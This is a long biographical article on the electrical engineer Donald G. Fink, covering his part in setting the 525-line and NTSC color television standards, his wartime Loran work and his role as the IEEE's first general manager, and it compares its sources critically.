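# Donald G. Fink: electronics engineer, editor and first general manager of the IEEE

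## MIT, Electronics magazine and the 525-line television standard, 1929–1941

Donald Glen Fink (1911–1996) was an American electrical engineer and technical editor. He edited the magazine *Electronics*, headed the Loran radio-navigation division at MIT's wartime Radiation Laboratory, and helped set the American standards for black-and-white and then color television. In 1963 he became the first general manager of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), and in 1966 he published an introduction to artificial intelligence for general readers.

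The IEEE was formed by merging the American Institute of Electrical Engineers (AIEE), the older society, which was strong in electric power, with the Institute of Radio Engineers (IRE), which drew people who worked on radio and electronics. Through his television work, Fink also dealt with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that licenses broadcasters and approves broadcast standards. He also joined the National Television System Committee (NTSC), an industry body that met in 1940–41 to set standards for black-and-white television and again in 1950–53 for color.

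### From MIT to *Electronics*

Fink grew up in Englewood, New Jersey. In the spring of 1929, while in high school, he won the county round of a national speaking contest on the US Constitution. He entered MIT the same year, where he edited the undergraduate technical journal and wrote a senior thesis on predicting how strongly a vacuum-tube circuit will oscillate. He received his bachelor's degree in electrical engineering in 1933 and stayed for a year as a research assistant in the electrical engineering and geology departments.

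In 1934 Fink joined *Electronics*, a McGraw-Hill monthly for working engineers, at first as a writer. In July 1938 the magazine reported that the manufacturers had finished drafting a set of television standards, and in March 1939 it covered receivers going into production. In February 1940 it set out the technical proposals of a dissenting firm, and that October it described a demonstration of color television. An editor there worked for none of the rival laboratories but had to follow them closely enough to explain their circuits to other engineers.

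Fink also wrote books for the same publisher, including one on neon signs (1935, with Samuel C. Miller), *Engineering Electronics* (1938) and *Principles of Television Engineering* (1940). The television book came out a year before the United States had a commercial television service and became the standard text for people developing television, according to SMPTE's *Obituaries*, the notices in the journal of the Society of Motion Picture and Television Engineers. *Obituaries* also states that the national standards committees recruited him when he was the magazine's editor-in-chief. That cannot be right for the first committee, because in the summer of 1940 he was a 28-year-old member of the staff, and he did not become editor-in-chief until 1946.

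Fink already had some standing. The honor society Eta Kappa Nu named him an "Outstanding Young Electrical Engineer" in 1940, according to *Donald Glen Fink*, Donald Christiansen's memorial tribute for the National Academy of Engineering. The society had set up the award in 1936 for engineers no older than 35. It judged them on service to the profession and cultural achievements as well as technical work (Swedberg, 2004, *Profiles in Engineering Leadership*). For 1938, it picked one winner from more than 40 candidates and gave two honorable mentions (*Eta Kappa Nu announces 1938 awards*, 1939). Christiansen's wording could mean that Fink won the award or that he received an honorable mention.

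### Lines, fields and bandwidth

Television sends a picture one strip, or scanning line, at a time. A beam in the camera sweeps across the image from left to right, drops a little and sweeps again, and a beam in the receiver has to trace the same path in step with it. A radio set will play whatever a station sends on its frequency, but a television set also has to match the station's scanning pattern, so the industry needed to agree on one before it sold many sets.

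Thirty complete pictures (frames) a second give acceptable motion, but a screen that lights up only thirty times a second flickers. American engineers therefore used interlacing, which sent each frame in two passes, first the odd-numbered lines and then the even-numbered ones. The screen lit up sixty times a second, while the transmitter sent no more detail than before. Most American power lines also ran at sixty cycles a second, and matching that frequency stopped power-supply hum from crawling through the picture.

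Interlacing works most simply with an odd number of lines, because each pass then ends halfway along a line and the next pass falls into the gaps. Timing circuits of the period divided one frequency down to another in stages, and were easier to build with small divisors. John Staples, in the CHRS Journal (2023), a magazine of the California Historical Radio Society, shows how this limited the choice of line counts. The numbers 441 (3 × 3 × 7 × 7) and 525 (3 × 5 × 5 × 7) have only small factors, while 507 (3 × 13 × 13) would require dividing by 13 twice.

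Detail along a line depends on bandwidth, the range of frequencies open to the picture signal. The finest pattern that a line can carry alternates light and dark, and one cycle of the signal covers one light element and one dark one. So:

elements per line = 2 × bandwidth ÷ (lines per frame × frames per second)

In 1936 the committees of the Radio Manufacturers Association (RMA) proposed 441 lines in a channel 6 MHz wide. Ordinary amplitude modulation sends two mirror-image copies of the picture signal, one on each side of the carrier frequency, which left room for only 2.5 MHz of video. In January 1939 the RMA's television committee adopted vestigial sideband transmission, which sends one copy in full and only a small part of the other. This raised the usable video bandwidth to about 4.2 MHz, but the committee left the number of lines at 441.

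The table shows how this affected the picture. The third column is calculated from the formula above. The fourth excludes the 14 percent of each line during which the beam is flying back, and is then multiplied by three-quarters to compare equal distances across and down, because the picture is four units wide and three high. The last column is the number of lines left after the beam's return to the top of the screen (414 of 441, or 492 of 525) multiplied by 0.7, one of several contemporary estimates of how much vertical detail a given number of lines delivers.

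| Lines | Video bandwidth | Elements per line, before blanking | Detail across | Detail down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 441 | 2.5 MHz | 378 | 244 | 290 |
| 441 | 4.2 MHz | 635 | 410 | 290 |
| 525 | 4.2 MHz | 533 | 344 | 344 |

At 2.5 MHz the 441-line picture was somewhat coarser across than down. The extra bandwidth all went into detail across, and the picture became lopsided the other way, 410 against 290. Bandwidth fixes the total, which at 4.2 MHz and 30 frames a second is 280,000 elements per frame before blanking, and the number of lines decides how to share it between the two directions. Going to 525 lines gives up some detail across for more detail down. (The exact tie in the last row depends on the factor of 0.7, and the engineers of 1941 disagreed about that factor.)

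Four decades later, in *The Forces at Work Behind the NTSC Standards*, Fink (1981) called the failure to raise the line count an error. He doubted it was an oversight and guessed that too many large companies were already backing the 441-line system.

### RCA's early start and the first NTSC

The largest of those companies was the Radio Corporation of America (RCA). The RMA submitted its full standards to the FCC in September 1938. The next month, before the commission had ruled, RCA announced that it would start a public television service using them. The service began on April 30, 1939, with a broadcast of President Roosevelt opening the New York World's Fair. Zenith and Philco, two rival manufacturers, had objected from the start. At FCC hearings in January 1940, Philco asked for about 800 lines at 24 frames a second. Allen B. DuMont Laboratories, which did not belong to the RMA, wanted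 neither number fixed and proposed receivers that could follow a range of line and frame rates.

On February 29, 1940, the FCC authorized limited commercial broadcasting from September but warned the industry not to freeze the standards. RCA took this as permission to sell. According to Udelson's *The Great Television Race* (1982), RCA ran a full-page advertisement in the New York papers on March 20, with stores offering its sets at sharply lower prices on the facing pages. Two days later the commission suspended its order, fearing that sets already sold would settle the standards by default. Critics accused it of meddling in ordinary salesmanship, and the Senate held hearings, where the FCC's chairman, James Lawrence Fly, admitted that the commission had misjudged the situation. In May the FCC ruled out any commercial service until the industry's engineers could agree on a single system.

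The dispute was both technical and commercial, since firms behind RCA in 1940 gained from every month of delay. Fly and Walter R. G. Baker, a General Electric executive and the RMA's director of engineering, came up with a committee open to any technically qualified company, whether or not it belonged to the RMA. The committee, called the NTSC, first met on July 31, 1940.

*Television Standards and Practice* (Fink, 1943), a selection of committee papers that Fink edited, gives the fullest account of how the committee worked. Fifteen companies, organizations and individuals sat on the main committee, which Baker chaired without a vote. Nine panels did the technical work, on subjects from transmitter power to the psychology of viewing. The minutes recorded every vote by name and every minority opinion, so a company that wanted to block a standard had to do it openly and give engineering reasons.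 In all, 168 people took part. They spent 4,000 man-hours in meetings and about as many traveling to them, watched 25 demonstrations and produced 600,000 words of reports and minutes. The 1981 paper gives 60,000 words, presumably a slip. It also gives the committee's duration as nine months, which is right if counted to the FCC's approval at the end of April 1941, though the last meeting came after a little over seven months.

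Most of the RMA's scheme survived the review. The RMA committees had spent years on it, and Fink thought in 1943 that the NTSC could not have finished so quickly without their work.

### From 441 lines to 525

Panel 7, the largest with 22 members, was responsible for the number of lines and voted 13 to 3 for 441. The majority argued that receivers would cost a little less and that a cheap set using only part of the bandwidth would lose picture quality more slowly. Fewer lines also made "ghosts", the displaced second images caused by signal reflections, less of a nuisance. But Panel 1, on which Fink sat, had favored more than 500 lines by an informal vote of 6 to 3, and Panel 2, which studied viewers, had pointed to a figure near 550.

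When the committee presented its progress report on January 27, 1941, the commissioners questioned the panel chairmen at length about the 441 lines. Baker then asked Fink for a brief comparing 441 with 525.

Fink began by arguing that a standard should limit later progress as little as possible, and so should rest on things that do not change. He therefore put human eyesight first, how well receivers used the signal second, and the shortcomings of current apparatus last, because engineers would fix them. This order was important to his argument in the brief, since the case for 441 lines relied heavily on the cheap receiver of 1941. Fink granted that such a receiver, using perhaps 2.5 MHz of the signal, might show a seriously degraded picture at 525 lines. But another of the committee's standards provided for 4.0 MHz, and he saw no sense in choosing the number of lines for a narrower signal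 than the one stations would send.

He then calculated how much bandwidth each candidate would need for equal horizontal and vertical detail, taking vertical detail as 0.8 of the visible lines. The 441-line picture needed 3.38 MHz, the 495-line picture 4.27 MHz and the 525-line picture 4.78 MHz. About 4.25 MHz was available, so 495 lines fit best, followed by 525. With a lower factor of 0.7, 525 lines needed 4.16 MHz and fit best. The lines of a 525-line picture were also closer together, which made the dark gaps between them harder to see.

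Fink ranked the three line counts on four criteria and added up the ranks, with the lowest total being best. The totals were 5 for 525, 7 for 495 and 10 for 441. The method is rough, since equal detail takes up two of the four criteria, one for each assumed factor. Fink conceded that 495 would win if equal detail counted three times as much as the other criteria. The brief does establish that 441 was too low for the bandwidth. Fink called the choice between 495 and 525 close.

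The main committee also had evidence from an experiment by Millard W. Baldwin Jr. of Bell Telephone Laboratories. He had projected motion-picture film slightly out of focus through a rectangular opening, so that every point in the picture spread into a small rectangle of light. By changing the opening's shape but not its area, he could blur the image more horizontally than vertically, or the reverse. Observers sitting 30 inches from a small screen had to say which of two images looked sharper, with no ties allowed. At the sharpness of television at the time, the balance between horizontal and vertical sharpness could vary widely before observers minded. Baldwin warned that this result applied only loosely to larger pictures.

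Baldwin's result removed the worry that 525 lines would give up too much detail across the picture, but it also weakened the argument that 441 lines were badly out of balance. The remaining difference was the visibility of the lines themselves, where 525 had a small, undisputed advantage. John V. L. Hogan, a member who changed his vote, reasoned in much the same way. He still thought 441 lines adequate, but Bell's experience and his own had satisfied him about relative detail, and he considered 525 slightly better for line structure. The committee adopted 525 lines at its final meeting on March 8, 1941. DuMont was the only company still objecting when the report reached the FCC. Commercial television opened on July 1.

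### Did Fink propose it?

Christiansen credits Fink with proposing 525 lines, but places the proposal after Fink's appointment as vice-chairman of the second NTSC in 1950. That date must be wrong, since stations had by then been broadcasting 525 lines for nine years. In the 1981 paper, Fink dates the decision correctly but does not mention any role of his own. Staples writes that Fink proposed the change "at the last minute".

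The 1943 volume shows that Fink wrote the recommendation. It reprints the brief in full under his name, and the brief ends with the wording he recommended for the standard: 525 lines, interlaced two to one. Fink edited the volume, and Udelson, who also names him as the proposer, relied partly on letters from Fink, so neither source is independent of him. But Baker, who had asked for the brief, wrote the book's foreword, and the committee's editorial board approved its publication less than two years after the vote. They would have known if someone else had written the recommendation.

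The number did not originate with Fink. Philco had been working with a 525-line system since 1938, and in August 1940 the Don Lee network in Los Angeles announced that its station would go to 525. One of the three dissenters on Panel 7 had also specifically asked for 525. According to Udelson, Baker wanted a compromise and Fink supplied the figure, but in Fink's 1943 account Baker had already named both numbers when he asked for the comparison. Fink's account, the earlier of the two, gives him less of the initiative and is probably the better one.

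It is also unclear how many votes the brief changed. Fink was not among the committee's listed members or alternates, so he presumably had no vote, and the caption to the group photograph describes him as editor of the committee's proceedings. In his introductory chapter, he attributed the change to the Bell demonstrations and to the more even field of light that closer lines give, and did not mention his brief. It seems fair to say that Fink wrote the technical case for 525 lines and formally recommended that number, and that the committee followed the recommendation for reasons that overlapped with his.

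Fink gave differing accounts of how much the number of lines mattered. In 1981 he called 441 lines an error that the NTSC had corrected. At about the same time, he stressed to Udelson that, according to Baldwin's findings, any number in the range under discussion would have worked if the bandwidth stayed fixed. He also told Udelson that the committee's most serious failure was accepting the 6 MHz channel, which had limited the detail in the picture before the debate over lines began.

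## Loran, radar and color television, 1941–1953

In 1941 Fink took leave from *Electronics* and joined MIT's Radiation Laboratory, which developed radar. He returned to the magazine in 1946. In 1942 he completed a master's degree at Columbia University and wrote *Microwave Radar*, a text for the laboratory on a subject that was then secret. In 1943 he took charge of the laboratory's Loran ("long-range navigation") Division, which was building a radio system that ships and aircraft could use to find their position far from land.

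### How Loran worked

Loran measured time, whereas the older method, radio direction-finding, gave a navigator bearings on two stations and placed the ship where the lines crossed. *Loran* (Pierce, McKenzie and Woodward, 1948), the team's own account of the system, classes it with the methods that find a position from differences in distance.

Two transmitting stations stood on shore at known points, usually 200 to 400 miles apart. One, the master, sent short radio pulses at regular intervals. The other, the slave, picked up each pulse, waited for a fixed delay and sent its own. The delay was long enough for the master's pulse to reach every ship first, so a navigator could tell the two apart. The ship's receiver displayed both pulses, and the navigator measured the time between them. The charts already allowed for the known delays, leaving the part of the interval that depended on the ship's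 position.

Radio waves travel about 300 meters in a microsecond (a millionth of a second), so:

difference in distance = 300 meters × time difference in microseconds

If the corrected time difference is 1,000 microseconds, one station is about 300 km farther from the ship than the other, but the distance to each is still unknown. The ship could be 100 km from one and 400 km from the other, or 400 and 700, or 1,000 and 1,300. All the points with the same difference form a hyperbola, a curve that bends around the nearer station. If the stations are 500 km apart, this curve crosses the line between them 100 km from the nearer one.

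The navigator then took a reading from a second pair of stations to get a second hyperbola, and the ship was where the two curves crossed. One station could belong to two pairs, so a coastal chain of stations provided crossing curves without doubling the number of transmitters.

A ship did not need a clock synchronized with the stations' clocks, because only the interval between the pulses mattered. A one-microsecond error in reading that interval shifted the line of position by about 150 meters directly between the stations, and by a greater distance farther out, where the hyperbolas spread apart. The ship also transmitted nothing. ETHW's *Milestone-Nomination:LORAN*, a proposal for a commemorative plaque, notes that this was important to the Atlantic convoys because they could use Loran without breaking radio silence. Signals from postwar transmitters reached about 700 nautical miles over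 the sea by day and about 1,400 at night, when the upper atmosphere reflected them.

### Fink's share of the work

Loran already worked when Fink took it over. The first pair of stations, at Montauk Point on Long Island and Fenwick Island in Delaware, were permanently on the air by June 1942, according to jproc.ca's *Loran A*, and the system became operational early in 1943. Melville Eastham, founder of General Radio, had run the group until then. J. A. Pierce of Harvard, its chief researcher, and colleagues credit Eastham with organizing it and with winning the armed services' support before the system was fully proven. Robert Dippy, who had originated the British system Gee, later helped improve the receivers and the station timers.

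Fink replaced Eastham in March 1943 and traveled overseas to install stations, according to ETHW, which does not name the ones he worked on. New stations in Greenland, Iceland, the Faeroes and the Hebrides opened late that year, completing the North Atlantic coverage, and he may well have gone to some of them. Walter Tierney managed all the Loran program's field activities, and the US Coast Guard, the Royal Navy and the Royal Canadian Navy ran the stations. The Coast Guard also built about twenty-five in the Pacific.

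Fink probably led the Loran group only briefly. Christiansen writes that he was an expert consultant to the Office of the Secretary of War from 1943 to 1946. J. C. Street, another member of the team, succeeded him as head of the group. In their preface, Pierce and colleagues credit both men with "many contributions" but specify only that each took on the administration in turn. Fink managed Loran during an important stage of its expansion, after the system was designed and the first stations were working but before most of the Pacific network was built.

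By the end of the war, about 70 Loran stations covered 60 million square miles at night, or three-tenths of the earth's surface. Manufacturers had delivered about 75,000 receivers.

Fink was also an observer at the U.S. atomic bomb tests at Bikini Atoll in July 1946. Christiansen does not say whether he went for the War Department or for the magazine, which he rejoined that year. The War Department gave him its Medal of Freedom in 1946, and he received a Presidential Certificate of Merit in 1948. The IRE made him a fellow in 1947. Its citation put his "espousal of high standards of technical publishing" ahead of his work on navigation.

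### Publishing the wartime work

Fink returned to *Electronics* in 1946 as editor-in-chief and held the post until 1952. The war had produced much new engineering that most engineers had never seen. In *Loran* (April 1946), the US Hydrographic Office told mariners that the system was no longer confidential. The Radiation Laboratory kept a staff on for at least six months after its work ended to write up its methods, which McGraw-Hill published in 28 volumes.

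McGraw-Hill published Fink's *Radar Engineering* in 1947, a year before the laboratory's volume on Loran. He had written on microwave radar for colleagues in 1942, but this book was on public sale. A Spanish edition appeared in 1949. *Electronics* covered the same material each month, and its staff included people who knew the work at first hand, such as A. A. McKenzie, one of the Loran volume's three authors, who was by then an associate editor. Fink was explaining new circuits to other engineers, as he had with television in the 1930s, but this time he had worked in the laboratory himself.

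### Two ways to send color

Fink returned to standards work because of color television. Peter Goldmark of the Columbia Broadcasting System (CBS) had shown the first NTSC a color picture in November 1940, and the committee had recommended further tests. By 1949 CBS wanted permission to broadcast in color.

The CBS system was field-sequential, meaning that it sent each field, or single pass down the screen, in one primary color. A disc of colored filters spun in front of the camera, and a second disc, turning in step in front of the receiver's tube, restored the colors one after another. The system sent 144 fields a second, so the viewer saw each color 48 times a second, fast enough for the eye to blend them.

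This speed made the CBS system incompatible with existing sets and reduced the detail in its picture. CBS cut the picture from 525 lines to 405, but its system still drew 29,160 lines a second (405 × 72, since two fields make up a frame), compared with 15,750 for a black-and-white set. Without an adapter, an ordinary set could not follow the CBS signal and showed no usable picture. Because each line had to be drawn in about half the time, a 4.2 MHz signal could carry only about 288 picture elements per line before allowing for blanking, compared with 533 in the existing system.

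RCA switched colors much faster, from dot to dot along each line. This dot-sequential system kept 525 lines and 60 fields a second, so existing sets could show its color broadcasts in black and white, and engineers called such a system compatible. CBS called its own system adaptable, meaning that owners could modify their sets. A third company, Color Television Inc., changed colors from line to line.

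Compatibility became more important every month as the number of sets grew. The FCC had stopped licensing new stations in September 1948 because it was running out of channels, but people kept buying receivers for the stations already approved. According to Television Digest (1950), there were 750,000 sets when the freeze began and close to 7 million by July 1950.

### Fink's evidence in 1949

When the FCC opened hearings on color in September 1949, Fink appeared as chairman of the Joint Technical Advisory Committee (JTAC), which the IRE ran with the RMA, the manufacturers' association. According to Television Digest (1949), he advised that if 6 MHz was enough for good color, the FCC should tentatively choose a compatible system, test it for six months and adopt it if it passed. If 6 MHz was too narrow, he advised putting color on microwave frequencies and leaving the existing television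 bands to black and white.

Commissioner R. F. Jones questioned Fink and the other industry witnesses harshly. He suspected them of holding color back and ganging up on CBS, and asked whether JTAC had described nine color systems just to set "paper" rivals against the real ones. His suspicions had some basis, since RCA had kept its system secret until August 25, a month before the hearing, and the witnesses from outside RCA were recommending compatibility without having seen RCA's system work. But Fink was asking for a trial, not immediate adoption, which answers much of the objection.

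CBS showed its pictures the following week. Television Digest judged the studio scenes superb, and viewers could follow a baseball in the outdoor scenes. The weak point was the black-and-white picture on old sets fitted with adapters, which was poorer than viewers were used to. The cost was also in dispute. Manufacturers who answered an RMA survey put the average black-and-white adapter at $57 to $66 and a color converter for a 10-inch set at $250 to $273, while the president of CBS said adding color to a set would cost $75.

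### The Condon committee

Fink sat on the Senate's advisory committee on color television. Broadcasting (1949) reported that the Senate Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce had asked for an investigation after some of its members alleged that color had been suppressed. Edward U. Condon, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, led the inquiry. Television Digest lists the other members as Newbern Smith of the same bureau, the consulting engineer Stuart L. Bailey, William L. Everitt of the University of Illinois, and Fink, the editor of *Electronics*.

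The Advisory Committee on Color Television's report, *Present status of color television*, came out in July 1950. The committee compared the three systems on nine criteria, including resolution, flicker, color fidelity and compatibility, but did not weight the criteria because the choice also involved social and economic questions. Television Digest counted RCA as superior on 11 factors and sub-factors, CBS on 9 and Color Television Inc. on 6. The committee named no winner, but it concluded that the capabilities and limits of each scanning method deserved the most weight.

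Fink had taken the same position in his 1941 brief, which gave the least weight to existing equipment. The principle favored RCA, whose equipment was awkward but whose scanning method had room to improve. Critics at the FCC and in the companies objected that the comparison mixed present and potential performance, and the objection seems fair. *Television Digest* also called the committee's impartiality beyond challenge, which is too generous to Fink. Although he had no stake in either company, he had recommended a compatible system to the FCC only ten months earlier.

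### The FCC chooses CBS

The FCC's report of September 1, 1950, instead favored CBS's color system over RCA's. The commission's chairman defended the decision to engineers that month, and *Color Television Standardization* (Coy, 1950) gives the reasons. RCA's picture had a visible pattern of dots and had never reproduced flesh tones correctly. Even trained operators tending its receivers during the demonstrations could not keep the colors aligned, so an ordinary household would have had little chance. CBS's color was good and its sets were easy to operate. The commission did not think it fair to deny color to 40 million families because the owners of 7 or 8 million sets might have to pay for adapters.

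The commissioners agreed that a compatible system would be desirable. Five of the seven were willing to wait and look at new developments if manufacturers built new sets that could receive both scanning patterns in black and white. The manufacturers would not commit to this, and in October the FCC adopted the CBS system. RCA fought the decision up to the Supreme Court and lost.

CBS began color broadcasts on June 25, 1951, and stopped on October 19. Almost nobody could receive them. In Fink's view, the Korean War gave CBS a convenient reason to give up.

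Three decades later Fink wrote that the FCC had "completely misread the portents". He mentions the dots in RCA's early picture but leaves out the wrong flesh tones and the hovering operators, which makes the commission look more foolish than it was. The FCC judged the pictures it saw reasonably well, but wrongly concluded that RCA's defects were fundamental. The Condon committee had already recommended a technique from the Hazeltine company that promised to reduce them, but the FCC had considered only the record of its own hearings, which did not include Hazeltine's work.

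### The second NTSC

Walter Baker, who had chaired the first NTSC, called a second one in January 1950, with Fink as vice-chairman. According to Television Digest (1950), Coy explained that the new committee served the industry and that the FCC did not want it mistaken for an official adviser. Fink recalled that Jones even accused the engineers who testified for compatible color of conspiring against the public interest. The FCC ignored the committee for two years, then let its own engineers attend.

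The NTSC started from RCA's system and rebuilt much of it. The camera produces red, green and blue signals, and the transmitter combines them according to how bright each color looks to the eye:

brightness = 0.30 × red + 0.59 × green + 0.11 × blue

It sends this sum as an ordinary 525-line picture, which an old set displays in black and white. Two more signals describe how the color at each point differs from gray. They travel on a subcarrier, a second carrier wave within the picture's band at about 3.58 MHz. The subcarrier's strength determines how vivid the color is, and its phase, the timing of its peaks against a reference wave, determines the hue. A short burst of the reference wave at the start of each line keeps the receiver synchronized.

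The extra signals fit because the energy of a television picture clusters around multiples of the line frequency, leaving gaps between them. The committee put the subcarrier in one of those gaps. The fine dots it produces on the screen therefore reverse from one scan of a line to the next, and the eye mostly averages them out.

Fink thought the most important improvement was the constant luminance principle, proposed by Loughlin, an engineer at Hazeltine. Under it, the subcarrier carries no brightness information, so interference with the subcarrier disturbs only the color, where the eye notices it less. Loughlin also proposed sending the brightness signal around the color-sampling circuits instead of through them. Together these changes removed the dot interference that had been the main fault of RCA's system.

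Other people made these inventions. Fink helped run the committee and edited its papers in *Color Television Standards*, as he had edited those of the first NTSC. The second committee had 315 members, compared with 168 in the first, and produced 18 mimeographed volumes totaling 4,100 pages. Its final vote was unanimous, and Goldmark of CBS seconded the motion.

Fink wrote that the NTSC lasted 32 months, but the dates he gave beside that figure, January 1950 for its start and March 1953 for its last meeting, are 38 months apart. Sources also disagree on when it finished. RCA (1953) dates the approval of the color specifications to February 2, 1953, while Fink (1976), in *Perspectives on television*, has the committee working until the middle of that year. He may have counted from the fall of 1950, when the NTSC set up a small group to decide whether to pursue compatible color, since November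 1950 to July 1953 is 32 months. The figure could equally be a mistake.

The FCC authorized the new standards in December 1953. They were compatible with existing sets, so owners did not have to replace them. By Fink's account, the public did not buy color receivers in large numbers until 1964, after RCA had invested more than $100 million.

### Looking back at the standards

Fink received awards for his television work for decades. SMPTE, the film and television engineers' society, gave him its Journal Award for a paper comparing color television with color film. Christiansen dates the award to 1955, but SMPTE's notice gives 1956, which is more likely for a paper published in June 1955. Fink also received a citation from the International Symposium on Television in 1971, the IEEE's Consumer Electronics Award in 1978 and SMPTE's Progress Medal in 1979. The Radio Club of America gave him citations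 named after David Sarnoff, the head of RCA, and Allen B. DuMont, whose company had opposed RCA's standards in 1940.

Fink wrote two histories of the NTSC committees, one in 1976 and a shorter one that he read to SMPTE in November 1980 and published the following June. In the second, he called the color committee possibly the most effective operation in the history of technical standardization. He pointed out that PAL, the most widely used color system, had borrowed its subcarrier and the constant luminance principle from NTSC. Fink had been vice-chairman of the committee he was praising, but PAL's borrowing is documented in the engineering record.

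He was more critical of the 6 MHz channel. With hindsight, he wrote, an 8 MHz channel with something like 700 lines would have been better. There would have been room for only three-quarters as many channels, but he thought the sharper picture was worth the loss. He showed no calculation for the 700 lines, and the formula behind the 1941 decision gives a slightly lower number. If all of the extra 2 MHz went to the picture, the video bandwidth would rise from 4.2 to about 6.2 MHz. The number of lines that gives equal horizontal and vertical detail grows with the square root of the bandwidth, so 525 lines would become about 640.

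He also thought that television might eventually need much less bandwidth. If receivers could store a whole frame, a station would have to send only what had changed since the last one, and he suggested that cheap digital memory might one day make this possible. When he gave the paper, Fink was chairman of SMPTE's study group on high-definition television, which was considering what should follow the 525-line picture. In 1991 he published *HDTV: Advanced Television for the 1990s* with K. Blair Benson.

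## Philco, the Institute of Radio Engineers and the founding of the IEEE, 1952–1974

In 1952 Fink left *Electronics* for Philco, the manufacturer that had fought RCA's television standards in 1940. He was its director of research until 1960 and then its vice-president for research. In 1962, after the Ford Motor Company took over Philco, he became director of its scientific laboratories.

Philco made transistors and computers in those years as well as television sets, so Fink directed research at a company that built the kind of machine he would write about in 1966. It is hard to say how closely he worked with computers, because Christiansen gives his posts and dates but names no project, and the book Philco published for him in 1954 was a guide to the theory and servicing of color television.

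### The *Proceedings* and the IRE presidency

In the same decade, Fink gave much of his spare time to the IRE. He sat on its board from 1949 to 1951 and from 1956 to 1960. He edited its journal, the *Proceedings of the IRE*, in 1956 and 1957 and served as IRE president in 1958.

The IRE had started the *Proceedings* as a quarterly soon after its founding in 1912 and had published it monthly since 1927. A volunteer edited it. According to ETHW's *History of IEEE Since 1984* (2020), the IEEE's own online history, authors could submit a paper without first presenting it at a meeting. The AIEE printed only papers its technical committees had accepted for a conference, and these took longer to appear. Neither ETHW nor Christiansen mentions any changes Fink made as editor or as president.

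He became president just after the IRE had overtaken the older society. It passed the AIEE in student members in 1956 and in total members in 1957, when both had more than 50,000. (ETHW also gives figures for 1947, 35,491 for the IRE and 21,037 for the AIEE, which contradict this. Someone has probably swapped them.)

### Why there were two societies

The AIEE was founded in 1884, when electrical engineering meant telegraphs, telephones and the first power stations. By the early 1900s people working in radio felt that it neglected them, and in 1912 two small wireless societies combined to form the IRE. The founders left "American" out of the name because radio crossed borders. The presidents of the two institutes discussed a merger as early as 1922, without result.

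By the 1950s the AIEE and the IRE did similar work but were organized differently. The AIEE's board and its committees held most of the power, while the IRE let specialists run their own affairs. From 1948 IRE specialists could form "professional groups", each with its own conferences and journal. The number of groups grew from two to 29 by 1961, covering fields such as antennas, information theory and electronic computers. Engineers in a new specialty could therefore stay in the IRE instead of leaving to found their own society.

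The two also differed over whom to admit. The AIEE asked candidates to show the ability of a graduate from an accredited engineering school. The IRE admitted anyone who professed an interest in the field, though it limited who could vote and hold office. It also gave honors more freely. In 1962 it made Grace Hopper a fellow, though she was neither an engineer nor a physical scientist. She had conceived the compiler, a program that translates instructions into a form the computer can run.

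This arrangement was hardest on students. The AIEE had 126 campus branches by 1947, the year the IRE opened its first. Professors taught electric power and electronics as one subject, but many schools had a branch of each society, and students had to choose between them or pay twice. The societies allowed joint student activities from 1950. Haraden Pratt, a former IRE president, later named students' preference for the IRE as a cause of the merger, according to ETHW's *Post-Merger Hindsights*, an archive list of letters about the merger. Another correspondent, Espenschied, attributed the merger to new technology. The two explanations are compatible, since electronics drew students to the IRE.

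### The merger

Serious merger talks began in 1961. An eight-man committee drew up "Principles of Consolidation", and the AIEE's board approved them early in 1962 with a few suggested changes, as reported in *Board of directors concerned mainly with proposed AIEE-IRE merger* (1962). AIEE members voted for the merger at Denver on June 18, with 87.1 percent in favor. IRE members approved it on July 10 by 36,221 votes to 5,489, or 86.8 percent. More than 60 percent of eligible members voted in each society. A new committee of seven men from each society then had until January 1, 1963, to arrange the details, according to Physics Today's *IRE+AIEE = IEEE* (1962).

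On July 31, three weeks after the IRE vote, the presidents of the two societies announced that Fink would be general manager. The 14-man committee had chosen him unanimously, according to *Donald G. Fink appointed general manager of IEEE* (1962) in the AIEE's magazine. Fink was a past president of the IRE, but he had also been a fellow of the AIEE since 1951, which must have made him easier for the older society to accept.

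Christiansen writes that Fink was secretary of "the merger committee" but does not say which one. If he means the 14-man committee, Fink was secretary of the committee that gave him the general manager's job.

Fink was working on the new society well before it existed. Archive lists at ETHW show him reporting on staff-planning meetings from September 1962. In October he sent a subcommittee recommendations on combining the two societies' technical groups, and in December he explained changes in the first budget to the merger committee. On January 3, 1963, he sent the staff a memo on how he would organize them.

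Some AIEE members felt that the other side had won. The archive list describes a December 1970 letter by one participant, Hooven, as being about "Merger as IRE take-over of AIEE". A good deal of evidence supports that description. The IEEE's structure was closer to the IRE's, and the AIEE entered the talks weaker in money and members. The *Proceedings* survived, while the AIEE's magazine, *Electrical Engineering*, could not attract enough advertising and closed. The AIEE's power engineers stayed outside the new technical structure until 1965. But nearly nine in ten AIEE voters had approved the merger, so "take-over" describes the outcome better than how it came about.

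### Running the IEEE

The merged society was mainly a publisher, with a budget of more than $5 million, and its founders wanted a full-time manager. Its presidents served for one year and had jobs elsewhere. The IEEE had seven presidents between 1963 and 1969, including executives from General Electric, Hewlett-Packard, AT&T and Westinghouse, while Fink stayed as general manager for eleven years.

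In that time the IEEE started a general magazine, *IEEE Spectrum*, in January 1964, and the same year combined the societies' rival technical committees under one board. It set up boards for education and for its regions, and in 1969 it sorted its 31 specialist groups into six divisions. In 1973 it opened a service center in Piscataway, New Jersey, because the staff had outgrown the New York headquarters. ETHW credits these changes to the directors and presidents, and Fink's own contribution is hard to identify. Christiansen, who worked under him, remembers him spending many lunch hours shut in his office, working on some project.

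The date Fink's title changed to executive director is also unclear. ETHW calls him general manager in 1970 and executive director in its account of a 1971 meeting, but that account is based on much later recollections.

Fink also helped write the IEEE's history. In December 1967 he asked a colleague, Hibshman, to collect material on the merger while the people involved could still supply it, and the letters from Pratt and Espenschied were among the results. For the IEEE's centennial in 1984, counted from the founding of the AIEE, he wrote a popular history, *Engineers & Electrons* (1983), with John Ryder. Ryder had been IRE president in 1955 and the IEEE's first editor. The book was the informal companion to a scholarly volume by the historian A. Michal McMahon. ETHW drew much of its material from the two books, so its account of these years is not fully independent of Fink.

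### Engineers out of work

The IEEE's founders had expected it to hold meetings and publish papers. Its members began asking for something else at the end of the 1960s, when spending on space and defense fell. NASA's budget dropped from nearly $6 billion in 1966 to $4.3 billion in 1969. Fink found from National Science Foundation figures that unemployment among electrical engineers had risen from 0.4 percent in 1965–68 to 4 percent in 1970 and 1971. Those who kept working often had to change employers, and many lost their pension rights each time.

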